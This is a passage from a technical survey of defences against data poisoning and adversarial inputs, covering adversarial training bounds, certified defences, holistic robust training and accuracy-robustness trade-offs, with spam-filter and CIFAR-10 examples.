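The proof holds for any classifier and any loss, and the developer needn't know which examples the attacker altered. But the training radius must be at least as large as the attacker's, and the search for the worst input must succeed. If future mail may also be altered by up to $\rho'$, then by the triangle inequality a training radius of $\rho+\rho'$ is enough to bound the adversarial loss on clean data.

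### How much accuracy comes back

A simple model of the data shows the drawback of the defence. One strong feature has mean $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail, and each of 30,000 weak features has mean $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. All have a standard deviation of 1. The best filter classifies 97.7% of clean mail correctly.

An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.02 against the label reverses how those features relate to the label. The best filter for the altered data relies on these reversed relationships and classifies only 15.9% of clean mail correctly. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 produces a filter that ignores the weak features, because the attacker could reverse any of them, and reaches 84.1% accuracy with the strong feature alone. This defence recovers most of the lost accuracy but discards information that was useful in the clean data.

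Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test images. The last two rows show variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | Clean training data | Range over six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 9.4–61.4 |
| With random noise | 94.3 | 10.5–63.4 |
| Adversarial | 85.2 | 82.8–86.7 |
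| GAIRAT | 81.9 | 79.6–82.8 |
| FAT | 87.4 | 84.2–89.0 |

One attack only adds a fixed random pattern to all the images of a class. Ordinary training on these images gave 10.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, although the photographs were still easy to recognise. Adversarial training gave 84.6%. Training with random noise of the same size helped very little, so the gain comes from searching for the worst input within the limit.

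In a separate experiment, the attacker could move each image a Euclidean distance of 0.5, but the best training radius was about 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the attack. The theorem gives no bound at those radii, so these attacks were weaker than the worst case it covers. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) likewise describes poisons as fragile even when the training radius is smaller than the attacker's.

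A larger radius neutralises more of the poison but lowers accuracy on clean data. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports a severe case in which adversarial training reduces a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 47.9% without any poisoning. In the same paper, adversarial training helped against the paper's own attack but did not bring accuracy back to that of a model trained on clean data. Tao and colleagues add that the defence may widen the differences in accuracy between groups.

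### A true bound that is too high

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, challenged the belief that a large enough training radius makes such attacks nearly harmless. When the attacker and the developer were both limited to perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their attack lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained models by 13.31 percentage points. This was seven times the effect of earlier attacks and equivalent to discarding 83% of the training images. The attack makes the features of different classes overlap, so the data become less useful for any training method.

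This is consistent with the theorem. The attack stays within the distance limit and doesn't change the labels, so the adversarial loss still bounds the clean loss. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the adversarial loss can be made low, and the attacker can keep it high.

In an extreme example, a single feature equals $+1$ for all spam and $-1$ for all legitimate mail, and the two classes are equally common. A threshold at 0 separates them perfectly. An attacker who can move each message by 1 can put every message at 0. Suppose the developer trains with a radius of 1. The threshold at 0 then has a worst-case error of 100%, because the attacker can push every message to the wrong side. A filter that labels everything spam has a worst-case error of 50%, and no filter does better. Adversarial training therefore selects this useless filter, whose error on clean mail is also 50%.

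The guarantee that remains also follows from the triangle inequality. Any position within $\rho$ of the altered input is within $2\rho$ of the clean one. If $\hat f$ minimises the adversarial risk on the poisoned data, then

$$R_{\text{clean}}(\hat f)\ \leq\ \min_f\ R^{\,2\rho}_{\text{clean}}(f),$$

where the right-hand side is the lowest adversarial risk on clean data at twice the radius. The attacker can do little harm if some classifier withstands changes of $2\rho$. On CIFAR-10 that is a lot to ask. The ResNet-18 that Le and colleagues attacked had an accuracy of 55.5% when each pixel could change by 8/255, and a limit of 16/255 could only lower it. The theory therefore leaves room for much more damage than the 13 points that Wen and colleagues caused.

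### A few invented examples

Adversarial training with a small radius gives no such bound if the attacker can invent messages, because an invented message may be far from every clean one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider an attacker who sees all $n$ clean examples, knows the developer's method and adds $\varepsilon n$ examples. He can't remove or change the clean ones, so he is weaker than the adversary in strong contamination. The developer deletes every example outside a feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, then trains a linear SVM on the rest.

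Suppose for now that the deletion removes none of the clean examples. For a fixed filter $w$, the most harm the attacker can do is to put all his examples at the feasible point with the highest loss. The total loss, divided by $n$, is then

$$U(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(w;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(w;x,y).$$

The trained filter has the lowest total loss on the combined data, so this total is at most $U(w)$ for every $w$. Losses are never negative, so the filter's loss on the clean examples is no higher than that total. The average clean loss after training is therefore at most $\min_w U(w)$, whatever the attacker adds.

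Dividing $U(w)$ by $1+\varepsilon$ gives the worst-case risk when a share $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the data is contamination from $\mathcal{F}$. The certificate is thus the solution of a DRO problem, although the developer trains by ERM. If a filter has an average hinge loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 1.5 anywhere in $\mathcal{F}$, the bound after adding 3% poison is 0.095. If its loss can reach 20 in $\mathcal{F}$, the bound weakens to 0.65.

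To compute the bound, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly find the worst feasible example for the current filter and adjust the filter. The examples they collect also form an attack, which shows how close to the bound an attacker can get. If the loss is convex and the feasible set is fixed, the total training loss this attack causes gets closer to the bound as the number of added examples grows.

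This result bounds test loss only approximately, assuming that the clean training loss is close to the test loss and that deleting outliers doesn't remove clean examples that matter. The method doesn't cover neural networks, because their training is non-convex and an attacker might steer it towards a bad solution. Computing $U$ also requires clean data, which a developer under attack doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the bound to judge a defence at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, and not as a guarantee for a deployed classifier.

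### When the attacker can move the filter for outliers

In Steinhardt and colleagues' experiments, the developer deleted examples that lay too far from the centre of their class, either overall or along the line joining the two class centres. At first, the developer knew the true centres. Even when the attacker added examples equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4% on handwritten ones and sevens or on photographs of dogs and fish. The certified limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs.

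Text was much easier to attack than images. On film reviews with 89,527 distinct words, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the defence used the true class centres. A set of 4,137 Enron emails, sorted into spam and legitimate mail, was also more vulnerable. The many irrelevant words leave the attacker a large feasible set of poison points without separating the classes any better. On both text datasets the upper bound was far above the damage the attack did, partly because the bound allowed fractional word counts.

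A real developer has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, this raised the error on ones and sevens from 1% to 40%, far above the 7% limit certified for known centres. On dogs and fish, the error rose from 1% to 22%. The attacker placed his examples together, which shifted the estimated centre of a class and turned the line along which the developer measured distance. Points far outside the original feasible set then passed the test. With at most 5% poison, the classifier for ones and sevens remained safe, with a worst-case training loss of 0.12.

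*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) also reports that a small fraction of poisoned data is often enough. The robust mean estimates described earlier directly address the weakness in the centres, but Steinhardt and colleagues did not test them.

### Poison, perturbation and sampling error in one set

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, combine both threats with sampling error. An attacker replaces a fraction of the training examples, and someone may later alter every test input slightly. Their method, holistic robust training, gives the opponent a separate allowance for each problem:

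- He may move every training example by up to $\rho$.
- He may move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability anywhere.
- He may then change the distribution within a KL radius $r$.

Write $\mathrm{LP}_\rho(P,Q')$ for the smallest share of probability that must move farther than $\rho$ to turn $P$ into $Q'$. The loss that training minimises is

$$L_{\text{HR}}(f)=\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]:\ \mathrm{LP}_\rho(\hat P_n,Q')\leq\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{KL}(Q',Q)\leq r\ \text{ for some } Q'\Big\}.$$

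When $\varepsilon=r=0$, this is adversarial training. When only $r$ is positive, it is DRO over the KL set from large deviations theory, and when only $\varepsilon$ is positive, it is DRO over a total variation set.

The opponent needs only $n+1$ points: the worst altered version of each training example and the worst example overall. Finding their weights is a convex problem. When $r=0$, the opponent simply moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the weight from the examples with the lowest adversarial losses to the worst example overall.

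In practice, the algorithm uses projected gradient descent to search for altered inputs and takes the highest loss in the current batch as the loss of the worst example. On the ten messages with one wrong label, setting $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\rho=r=0$ gives a loss of 0.82, compared with the ordinary mean of 0.53. The mislabelled message now has 20% of the weight, twice its share under ERM. As with the Wasserstein set of Nietert and colleagues, this extra weight doesn't invalidate the bound on the loss.

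### What the probability bound requires

The theorem compares this training loss with $L_{\text{test}}(f)$, the average loss on altered test inputs. Suppose that the true fraction of poison is at most $\varepsilon-\delta$ and that the test alterations stay at least $\delta$ inside the allowance $\rho$. Then

$$\Pr\big[L_{\text{HR}}(f)\geq L_{\text{test}}(f)\ \text{for every } f\big]\ \geq\ 1-\Big(\frac4\delta\Big)^{m(\delta)}e^{-rn},$$

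where $m(\delta)$ is the number of balls of radius $\delta$ needed to cover all possible examples. The loss must be bounded. The number of parameters doesn't appear, which matters for overparameterised networks.

The bound also depends on the number of balls, which grows very fast with the number of features. For ten features that range over a unit cube and $\delta=0.1$, at least 3.9 billion balls are needed. With $r=0.1$, the right-hand side is negative for any sample of fewer than about 140 billion examples. For a fixed $\delta$, the factor in front of $e^{-rn}$ is constant, so the bound becomes useful for large enough $n$, but for photographs the theorem gives no practical confidence level.

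The training algorithm also finds only an approximate worst case. Bennouna and colleagues observed that their training loss still exceeded the adversarial test loss with high probability, while the training losses of the competing methods did not. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the attacks they ran and does not prove that the result holds for all attacks within the limits.

### Results of holistic robust training

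The main comparison used CIFAR-10 in five settings. To increase sampling error, Bennouna and colleagues trained on a random quarter of the data. To poison the data, they flipped 10% of the training labels at random. They also altered test images by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1. The table gives mean percentage error rates over ten trials. DPA trains networks on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

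| Method | Clean | Altered tests | Less data, flipped labels | Less data, altered tests | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic robust | 9.0 | 18.5 | 25.3 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Adversarial training | 10.6 | 20.2 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 40.6 |
| KL DRO | 9.0 | 38.1 | 28.4 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
| Total variation DRO | 9.8 | 40.8 | 25.3 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| DPA | 15.6 | 39.2 | 35.4 | 50.3 | 49.6 |
| DPA with adversarial training | 18.6 | 27.8 | 37.0 | 47.1 | 45.2 |
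| ERM | 9.4 | 35.4 | 28.8 | 43.9 | 52.2 |

Holistic robust training had the lowest error in every column, though it tied with KL DRO on clean data and with total variation DRO on flipped labels. Both are special cases of it, so the ties suggest that validation picked the allowances that suited each setting. The clearest gain is in the last column, where its error was 4.0 points lower than adversarial training's and 15.6 points lower than ERM's. Bennouna and colleagues report the same findings on MNIST.

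Random flips are label noise, whereas a poisoner would choose the most damaging examples. The table is therefore weak evidence about a determined poisoner, although the theorem covers that case. Total variation DRO gives more weight to high losses, so it is a little surprising that it helped with flipped labels. The extra weight on the largest loss may have helped by discouraging confident predictions, as label changes do in robust logistic regression.

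The allowance for sampling error addresses a known problem with adversarial training, which often performs worse on test data if training continues too long. After 200 passes through CIFAR-10, adversarial training had an error of 53.9% on altered test images, compared with 46.8% at its best point. Holistic robust training had an error of 49.6% after 200 passes and 47.8% at its best point. Stopping adversarial training early still gave a lower error than holistic robust training, 46.9%, but the developer has to work out when to stop.

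Holistic robust training adds little computation for large networks. It took about 6% longer than adversarial training for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, with a small network, it took more than four times as long, because choosing the weights was then a large part of the computation.

### Certificates for single predictions

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, certify individual predictions, whereas a bound on average loss doesn't show whether an attacker could have changed a particular one. Their framework also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test input. The developer sets separate limits on how many training examples the attacker may alter, how much their features may change, how much their labels may change, and how much the test input may change. A certificate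 means that no attack within these limits changes the prediction.

The method randomises the whole of training. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of the training data.
2. Add random noise to its features and labels.
3. Add noise to the test input.
4. Train a classifier and record its prediction for that input.

The final answer is the label with the most votes. An attack changes the probability of each randomised training set, and an f-divergence limits the size of that change. The divergence compares distributions over entire training sets, rather than over single messages as in DRO.

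Suppose the true data give the leading label a vote share of at least $\theta_a$ and every other label at most $\theta_b$. Rose and Oprea find the smallest lead that remains when the shares can change only within the divergence limit. The prediction is certified if that lead is positive. The simplest version uses total variation distance, which is an f-divergence. If the distance is at most $t$, the leading label can lose at most $t$ of the vote share and another label can gain at most $t$, so the prediction stands whenever $\theta_a-\theta_b>2t$.

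For example, suppose each subsample consists of 100 random draws from 10,000 messages, with no added noise. If the attacker altered 20 messages, about 18.1% of the subsamples contain at least one of them. The others are unaffected, so $t$ is at most 0.181 and the lead can shrink by at most 36 percentage points. The method therefore certifies a vote of 75% to 25% for "spam", which has a lead of 50 points. If the attacker altered 50 messages, the lead could shrink by 79 points, and the method would not certify this vote.

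Noise helps if the attacker can make only small changes. Suppose he altered 50 messages but left their labels alone, and moved each message by no more than half the standard deviation of Gaussian noise that the developer adds to every feature. A subsample with one altered message then has nearly the same distribution as before, at a total variation distance of about 0.20. Sorting the subsamples by how many altered messages they contain and averaging the distances gives $t=0.086$. The lead can shrink by at most 17 points, so the same vote is certified again. This method lets Rose and Oprea combine many types of noise and attack without a new proof for each. Other divergences can give tighter certificates than total variation.

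Developers can compute these certificates from data that may already be poisoned, whereas the outlier-removal bound requires the clean data. If the attacker altered at most 50 messages, the clean dataset differs from the poisoned one in only those messages, so it lies within the same limits. This is the symmetry that proved the bound for adversarial training, applied here to whole datasets. A certified prediction is therefore the one the developer would have got from clean data. The vote shares are estimated from a finite number of trained classifiers, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, and training so many classifiers takes a lot of computation. The limits also assume that the attacker replaces examples and doesn't add or remove any.

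A certified prediction can still be wrong. A method that labels every message legitimate gives the same answer whatever the training data, so all its predictions are certified, including those on spam. To measure accuracy, the developer needs test messages with correct labels. If 70% of the predictions on these messages are both certified and correct, no attack within the certificate's limits could have reduced accuracy on the test set below 70%.

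Bounds on average loss, by contrast, can hold even when a classifier fails on an entire small group of inputs. A guarantee of at most 7% errors allows 700 errors in 10,000 messages. If 200 of those messages are bank alerts, the filter could misclassify all of them and still meet the guarantee.

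## The cost in average accuracy

A classifier that protects every small group, or every slightly altered input, usually makes more errors on ordinary data than one trained for ordinary data alone. The number of extra errors depends on what the developer compares. Only the extra errors that come from the problem itself, rather than from how the developer trained the classifier, are unavoidable.

### Which average, and which worst case

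In the newsletter example, filter B's error rate was 0.7 percentage points higher than filter A's on a mixture with 10% newsletters. On a test set that is half letters and half newsletters, A's error rate is 16% and B's is 7.5%, so B's robustness does not reduce average accuracy there. Researchers sometimes weight examples equally when averaging and sometimes weight groups equally. Below, the ordinary error is the error rate under the clean distribution, and the worst-case error is the highest error rate over a stated ambiguity set. A filter is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate improves one of these two rates without worsening the other. The trade-off curve consists of the Pareto-optimal filters.

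To see where a loss comes from, write $R$ for the ordinary error and compare five rules. Let $f^*$ have the lowest ordinary error of all possible rules and $g^*$ the lowest worst-case error. Let $g_{\mathcal F}$ have the lowest worst-case error within the developer's class of models, let $g_n$ be the best in that class when the ambiguity set is centred on the sample, and let $\hat g$ be what the algorithm returns. Then

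$$R(\hat g)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(g^*)-R(f^*)}_{\text{problem}}+\underbrace{R(g_{\mathcal F})-R(g^*)}_{\text{model class}}+\underbrace{R(g_n)-R(g_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{sample}}+\underbrace{R(\hat g)-R(g_n)}_{\text{algorithm}}.$$

Every term except the problem term can be negative. More data normally shrinks the sample term, though not to zero if the data are contaminated. ERM also has model, sample and algorithm terms, so a measured gap between ERM and a robust method combines all of these effects.

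Worst-case performance needs to be measured as carefully as average performance. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* argues that researchers rarely measure the robustness they gain by giving up average accuracy, which makes it hard to answer the criticism that DRO is too conservative. It proposes measuring worst-case sensitivity, the rate at which the expected loss rises as the ambiguity set starts to grow from a single distribution. This rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses for smooth f-divergences, but equals the difference between the highest and lowest loss for total variation, so a classifier can be robust by one measure and fragile by the other.

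### Why a little robustness can be cheap

Let $A(\theta)$ be the average loss of a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $B(\theta)$ be the quantity the robust method penalises, such as the variance of the losses. Training minimises $A(\theta)+tB(\theta)$, where $t$ is the weight on robustness and $t=0$ gives ERM.

The slope of the average loss $A$ is zero at the ERM solution. If $A$ is smooth and curves upward there, a small step of length $s$ raises it by an amount proportional to $s^2$. The slope of the penalised quantity $B$ is generally not zero there, so the same step can lower $B$ by an amount proportional to $s$. The best step length is proportional to $t$, so $A$ rises in proportion to $t^2$ while $B$ falls in proportion to $t$.

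Suppose $A=\theta^2/2$ and $B=(\theta-1)^2/2$, and $\theta$ is chosen to minimize $A+tB$. With $t=0.1$, the minimum is at $\theta=0.091$, where $A$ is about 0.004 higher than at $\theta=0$ and $B$ is about 0.087 lower. With $t=1$, $A$ is 0.125 higher and $B$ is 0.375 lower. With $t=10$, $A$ is 0.413 higher and $B$ is 0.496 lower. Most of the increase in $A$ therefore occurs between $t=1$ and $t=10$, where $A$ rises by 0.288 and $B$ falls by only 0.121.

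Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, proved a version of this for DRO. Their opponent reweights the examples and pays $1/\delta$ per unit of f-divergence, so a larger $\delta$ means more robustness. For small $\delta$ the worst-case objective is approximately

$$\text{mean loss}+\frac{\delta}{2\phi''(1)}\times\text{variance of the losses}.$$

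In large samples, the mean loss on new data rises by order $\delta^2$ and the variance falls by order $\delta$. In a finite sample, the mean also shifts up or down by order $\delta/n$. DRO can therefore beat ERM even on average, but the gain is small and disappears as the sample grows.

If the developer sets a radius $\rho$ instead of a penalty, the weight $t$ is proportional to $\sqrt\rho$ for smooth f-divergences, so a small radius raises average loss by an amount proportional to $\rho$. For a linear filter with a Wasserstein set and the logistic loss, $t$ equals $\rho$ and the increase in average loss grows like $\rho^2$.

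Gotoh and colleagues tested their method on 569 breast cancer records, using logistic regression with ten features and a KL penalty. At $\delta=0.2$, the average log-likelihood was 1.1% better than without robustness, and its variance was 33% lower. At $\delta=0.4$, the average was about the same as without robustness, and the variance was almost 40% lower. In a portfolio problem with only 50 months of data, every level of robustness lowered expected utility, but $\delta=3$ lowered it by only 0.07% while cutting the variance by 42%. A developer who tuned $\delta$ for the best average in the portfolio problem would have chosen zero and forgone this reduction in variance.

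They estimated these figures with the bootstrap. They drew new samples from the original one, trained on each at several values of $\delta$, and evaluated the trained models on the original sample. This treats the original sample as the truth, including any wrong labels.

More data doesn't remove the reason to make a classifier robust. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, split a Bayesian model's sensitivity into two parts. One part concerns unknown parameters, such as the share of newsletters in the mail, and vanishes as more data make it possible to estimate them precisely. The other concerns the assumed distribution of messages once those parameters are known, and usually remains.

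### When the argument fails

The argument describes only the start of the trade-off, because Gotoh and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover large $\delta$. The theorem also assumes strictly concave rewards, which correspond to strictly convex losses. Their experiments suggest that at large $\delta$ the average reward falls faster and faster while the variance hardly improves. The coin-toss rule of minimax classification is an extreme case. It was wrong half the time, while calling everything spam was wrong 30% of the time.

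The argument also needs smoothness. With the 0-1 loss and a few candidate filters, error can't change gradually, so a slight increase in the weight can switch the choice from one filter to another and add the whole difference in error at once. A weaker guarantee holds for any functions $A$ and $B$. Since the trained model minimises $A+tB$ exactly, $A$ can rise by at most $t$ times the fall in $B$.

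When some training labels are wrong, giving up a little average accuracy may not produce the intended robustness. In the earlier sample of ten messages, the losses had a variance of 0.75. If the mislabelled message had its correct label, the variance would be 0.08. Nearly nine tenths of the apparent fragility comes from that one wrong label, and fitting it better is the way to reduce the variance with the least loss of average accuracy. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that a favourable reweighting, the opposite of a worst case, can also lower the expected loss on new data, but it makes the solution more sensitive to errors in the model. Robust statistics makes this trade-off to ignore outliers.

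### A conflict that more data can't remove

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p=0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features has mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

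The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. If $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, the sign of this average matches the label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03. An opponent who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the means of all the weak features, and a classifier that relies on them is right less than 1% of the time. The same change barely affects the strong feature.

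The strong feature is misleading on 5% of inputs. Any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy errs on at most 1% of all inputs, so it gets at least four fifths of the misleading cases right. In those cases it must follow the weak features rather than the strong one.

Now let the opponent reverse the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right. The result looks exactly like a misleading case from the other class. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time, and now it is wrong. It gets at most a fifth of these inputs right, and they make up 95% of the data, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. (On the other 5%, every feature now points to the wrong label. Getting some of those right would use up the permitted errors less efficiently.) In general, an ordinary error of $\delta$ limits robust accuracy to

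$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can reach at most 76% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both measures. The conflict between the two measures is unavoidable, but the robust classifier gives up at most five percentage points of ordinary accuracy. A developer who insists on those last few points loses far more robust accuracy than they gain in ordinary accuracy.

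The second-order argument doesn't apply here. If the developer minimises the ordinary error plus $t$ times the robust error, the best rule uses the weak features when $t$ is below $1/19$ and the strong feature when $t$ is above it. Randomly mixing the two rules gives a straight trade-off line, so each point of ordinary accuracy given up adds 19 points of robust accuracy from the start.

The proof does not depend on the sample size, so the loss belongs to the problem term. Tsipras and colleagues also show that an SVM trained on the full distribution uses the weak features and has less than 1% robust accuracy, while one trained on the worst case reaches $p$ in both standard and robust accuracy. ERM would therefore not find the robust rule even with unlimited data.

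### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that common image datasets differ from this example, in which the classes overlap, so that inputs with different labels can be arbitrarily close together. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and they prove that for any such distribution, some classifier makes no errors even when an opponent moves each input by up to $r$.

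For two classes, let $D_+(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible spam message and $D_-(x)$ the distance to the nearest possible legitimate one. Define the score

$$f(x)=\frac{D_-(x)-D_+(x)}{2r}.$$

On genuine spam, $D_+$ is zero and $D_-$ is at least $2r$, so the score is at least 1. Moving a message by some distance changes each of $D_+$ and $D_-$ by at most that distance, so a move shorter than $r$ changes the score by less than 1. The score therefore stays positive, and the message is still classified as spam.

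Yang and colleagues measured the separation in four image datasets, using the largest change in any pixel value as the distance.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training data | Smallest distance within training data | Twice the usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.200 |

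The distances are between images with different labels, and all of them exceed twice the attack limit, as the theorem requires. The SVHN figure leaves out three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicated image with two different labels. With both copies in the data, the smallest distance is zero, so a single wrong label can make well-separated classes appear to overlap. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's classes, also had duplicates and a few very noisy images.

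The theorem applies to whole distributions, but the measurements cover only finite samples. Close pairs could exist without appearing in either the training or the test set, though Yang and colleagues argue that they must then be rare. Constructing the classifier in the proof also requires knowing every input that each class can produce, so the proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists but not how to learn one from examples.

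The proof also assumes a separate perturbation limit for every input. If the whole CIFAR-10 distribution were as well separated as the training images, $r$ would be 0.106. An adversary limited only to an average perturbation of 8/255 could then move up to 30% of the images to the decision boundary of the proof's classifier by leaving the others unchanged. If the limit applied to the root-mean-square perturbation instead ($p=2$), the adversary could move up to 9%. Separation therefore ensures that accuracy need not conflict with ordinary adversarial robustness, but it does not ensure this for robustness to every Wasserstein set.

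### Exact curves for Wasserstein opponents

Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, studied this kind of opponent with unlimited data, which leaves only the problem and the model class as possible causes. In their classification model, the inputs of class $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The classifier is linear, and the opponent's set has order $p=2$ and leaves the labels alone. They show that both error rates depend on the weights $w$ through just two numbers,

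$$a=\frac{\mu\cdot w}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}},\qquad b=\frac{w^\top\Sigma w}{\|w\|_*^2}.$$

The number $a$ is how many standard deviations each class mean lies from the boundary, and it alone determines the ordinary error. The square root of $b$ converts standard deviations into the distance the opponent must move the data.

If distance is Euclidean and the features are uncorrelated with equal variances, $b$ is the same for all weights. Both error rates then fall as $a$ grows, and the weights $w=\mu$ minimize both, so there is no trade-off at any radius.

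The trade-off returns if distance means the largest change in any one feature, because the opponent can then change every feature by that amount without increasing the distance. Suppose there are two features, each with standard deviation 1. Their means are 2 and 1 for spam, and −2 and −1 for legitimate mail. Let the radius be 0.5. The opponent moves the inputs nearest the boundary first, and the error rates are as follows.

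| Weights | Ordinary error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.3% | 30.9% |
| (5, 1) | 1.5% | 28.9% |
| (1, 0) | 2.3% | 28.3% |

Reducing the second weight from half the first to a fifth raises the ordinary error by 0.3 percentage points and lowers the worst-case error by 2.0. Dropping the second feature raises the ordinary error by another 0.7 points and lowers the worst-case error by only 0.6 more. The normal distribution spreads inputs smoothly around the boundary, so the second-order argument applies even to the 0-1 loss.

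Mehrabi and colleagues trace the whole curve by minimising weighted sums of the two error rates. They justify this by treating the 0-1 loss as convex, which it isn't, so the method could miss some Pareto-optimal classifiers. The result for Euclidean distance doesn't depend on that assumption. In a regression experiment with random features, a simple kind of two-layer network, widening the network from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both risks but didn't remove the trade-off between them.

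### What trained networks lose

Image classifiers often lose a lot of accuracy when they are made robust to small changes, although the measured separation suggests they should lose little. In tests by Tao and colleagues, adversarial training lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 85.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute such losses to current training methods. The three most robust methods they examined, including adversarial training, all had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap and improved test accuracy for the two methods other than adversarial training.

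This points to the sample term. Bennouna and colleagues prove that the expected gap between training and test loss under adversarial training equals the gap for ERM plus a positive amount, which they call an adversary shift. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well, and stresses the amount of training data.

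But more data can also increase the cost. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few images, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because it acted as a regulariser. As they added data, the ordinary network became more accurate than the robust one. With little data, both methods overfit, and the robust one may overfit less. With plenty of data, the difference depends more on the problem, the model class and the algorithm.

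Recent networks have recovered much of the lost accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 network under the order-2 attack by Le and colleagues in 2025 had 93.7% accuracy on unaltered images, almost as high as the ordinary ResNet-18 in the earlier test. The two networks differ in more than their robustness, so an ordinary network that matched the newer one in other respects might score higher still. Even so, a nine-point loss is clearly not inherent in CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy remains low, at 42.6% under that attack.

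### Robustness to altered inputs and accuracy across groups

Protecting a classifier against altered inputs can also change which groups it classifies accurately. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) starts from a finding by Moayeri and colleagues that adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on misleading clues, such as the background in a photograph of a bird. This lowers accuracy for groups in which the clue suggests the wrong label.

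Their model has a core feature that always follows the label and a spurious feature that agrees with the label for a fraction $\zeta$ of the training examples. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, then alter every training input in the direction that most reduces its margin, limiting either the largest change in any feature or the Euclidean length of the change. They fit a second classifier to the altered data and test both classifiers on unaltered data in which all four groups are equally common.

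When the limit is on the largest change to any feature, the opponent shifts both features by the same amount against the label. This removes a larger fraction of the weaker feature's average link to the label. Suppose the core feature's average link is 1, and the spurious feature has mean 2 when it agrees with the label and $-2$ when it doesn't. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 70% of the time, its average link is 0.8. A shift of 0.1 leaves 0.9 for the core feature and 0.7 for the spurious one, so the core feature's relative advantage grows. If the spurious feature agrees 95% of the time, its average link is 1.8. The same shift then leaves 0.9 and 1.7, so the spurious feature's relative advantage grows.

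Wang and colleagues find this pattern in their theory and in simulations. When $\zeta$ is moderate, alterations limited by the largest change improve balanced accuracy over a wide range of settings. When $\zeta$ is high, they improve it only if the core feature separates the classes better than the spurious one. Euclidean alterations do not consistently improve it. Standard adversarial training, which recomputes the alterations at every step, gave similar results in the simulations.

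The measure is mean accuracy over groups, not worst-group accuracy. In a model with two features, any shift towards the core feature improves both the mean and the worst-group accuracy. This may not hold for real images, where a method could raise the mean by improving groups that were already easy. Wang and colleagues tested only synthetic data with correct labels, and they note that a feature's separability is hard to measure in real data.

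Training on known groups allows a more direct comparison of the accuracy lost and gained. On CelebA with a strong penalty, Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points and raised worst-group accuracy by 48.9 points, a far better trade-off than tying the weights within classes achieved on the Adult data. Both tests used the groups that the developers had trained for.

### Wrong labels in the test data

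All these comparisons assume correct test labels. Suppose each label in a two-class test set has a 10% chance of being wrong. On a mislabelled input, a wrong prediction counts as correct towards average accuracy. It counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier is also wrong on every perturbed version of the input that the adversary can reach, which happens less often. Wrong labels therefore distort the two measures differently, as in this hypothetical comparison.

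| | Ordinary accuracy, correct labels | Robust accuracy, correct labels | Wrong at every position | Ordinary accuracy, 10% flipped | Robust accuracy, 10% flipped |
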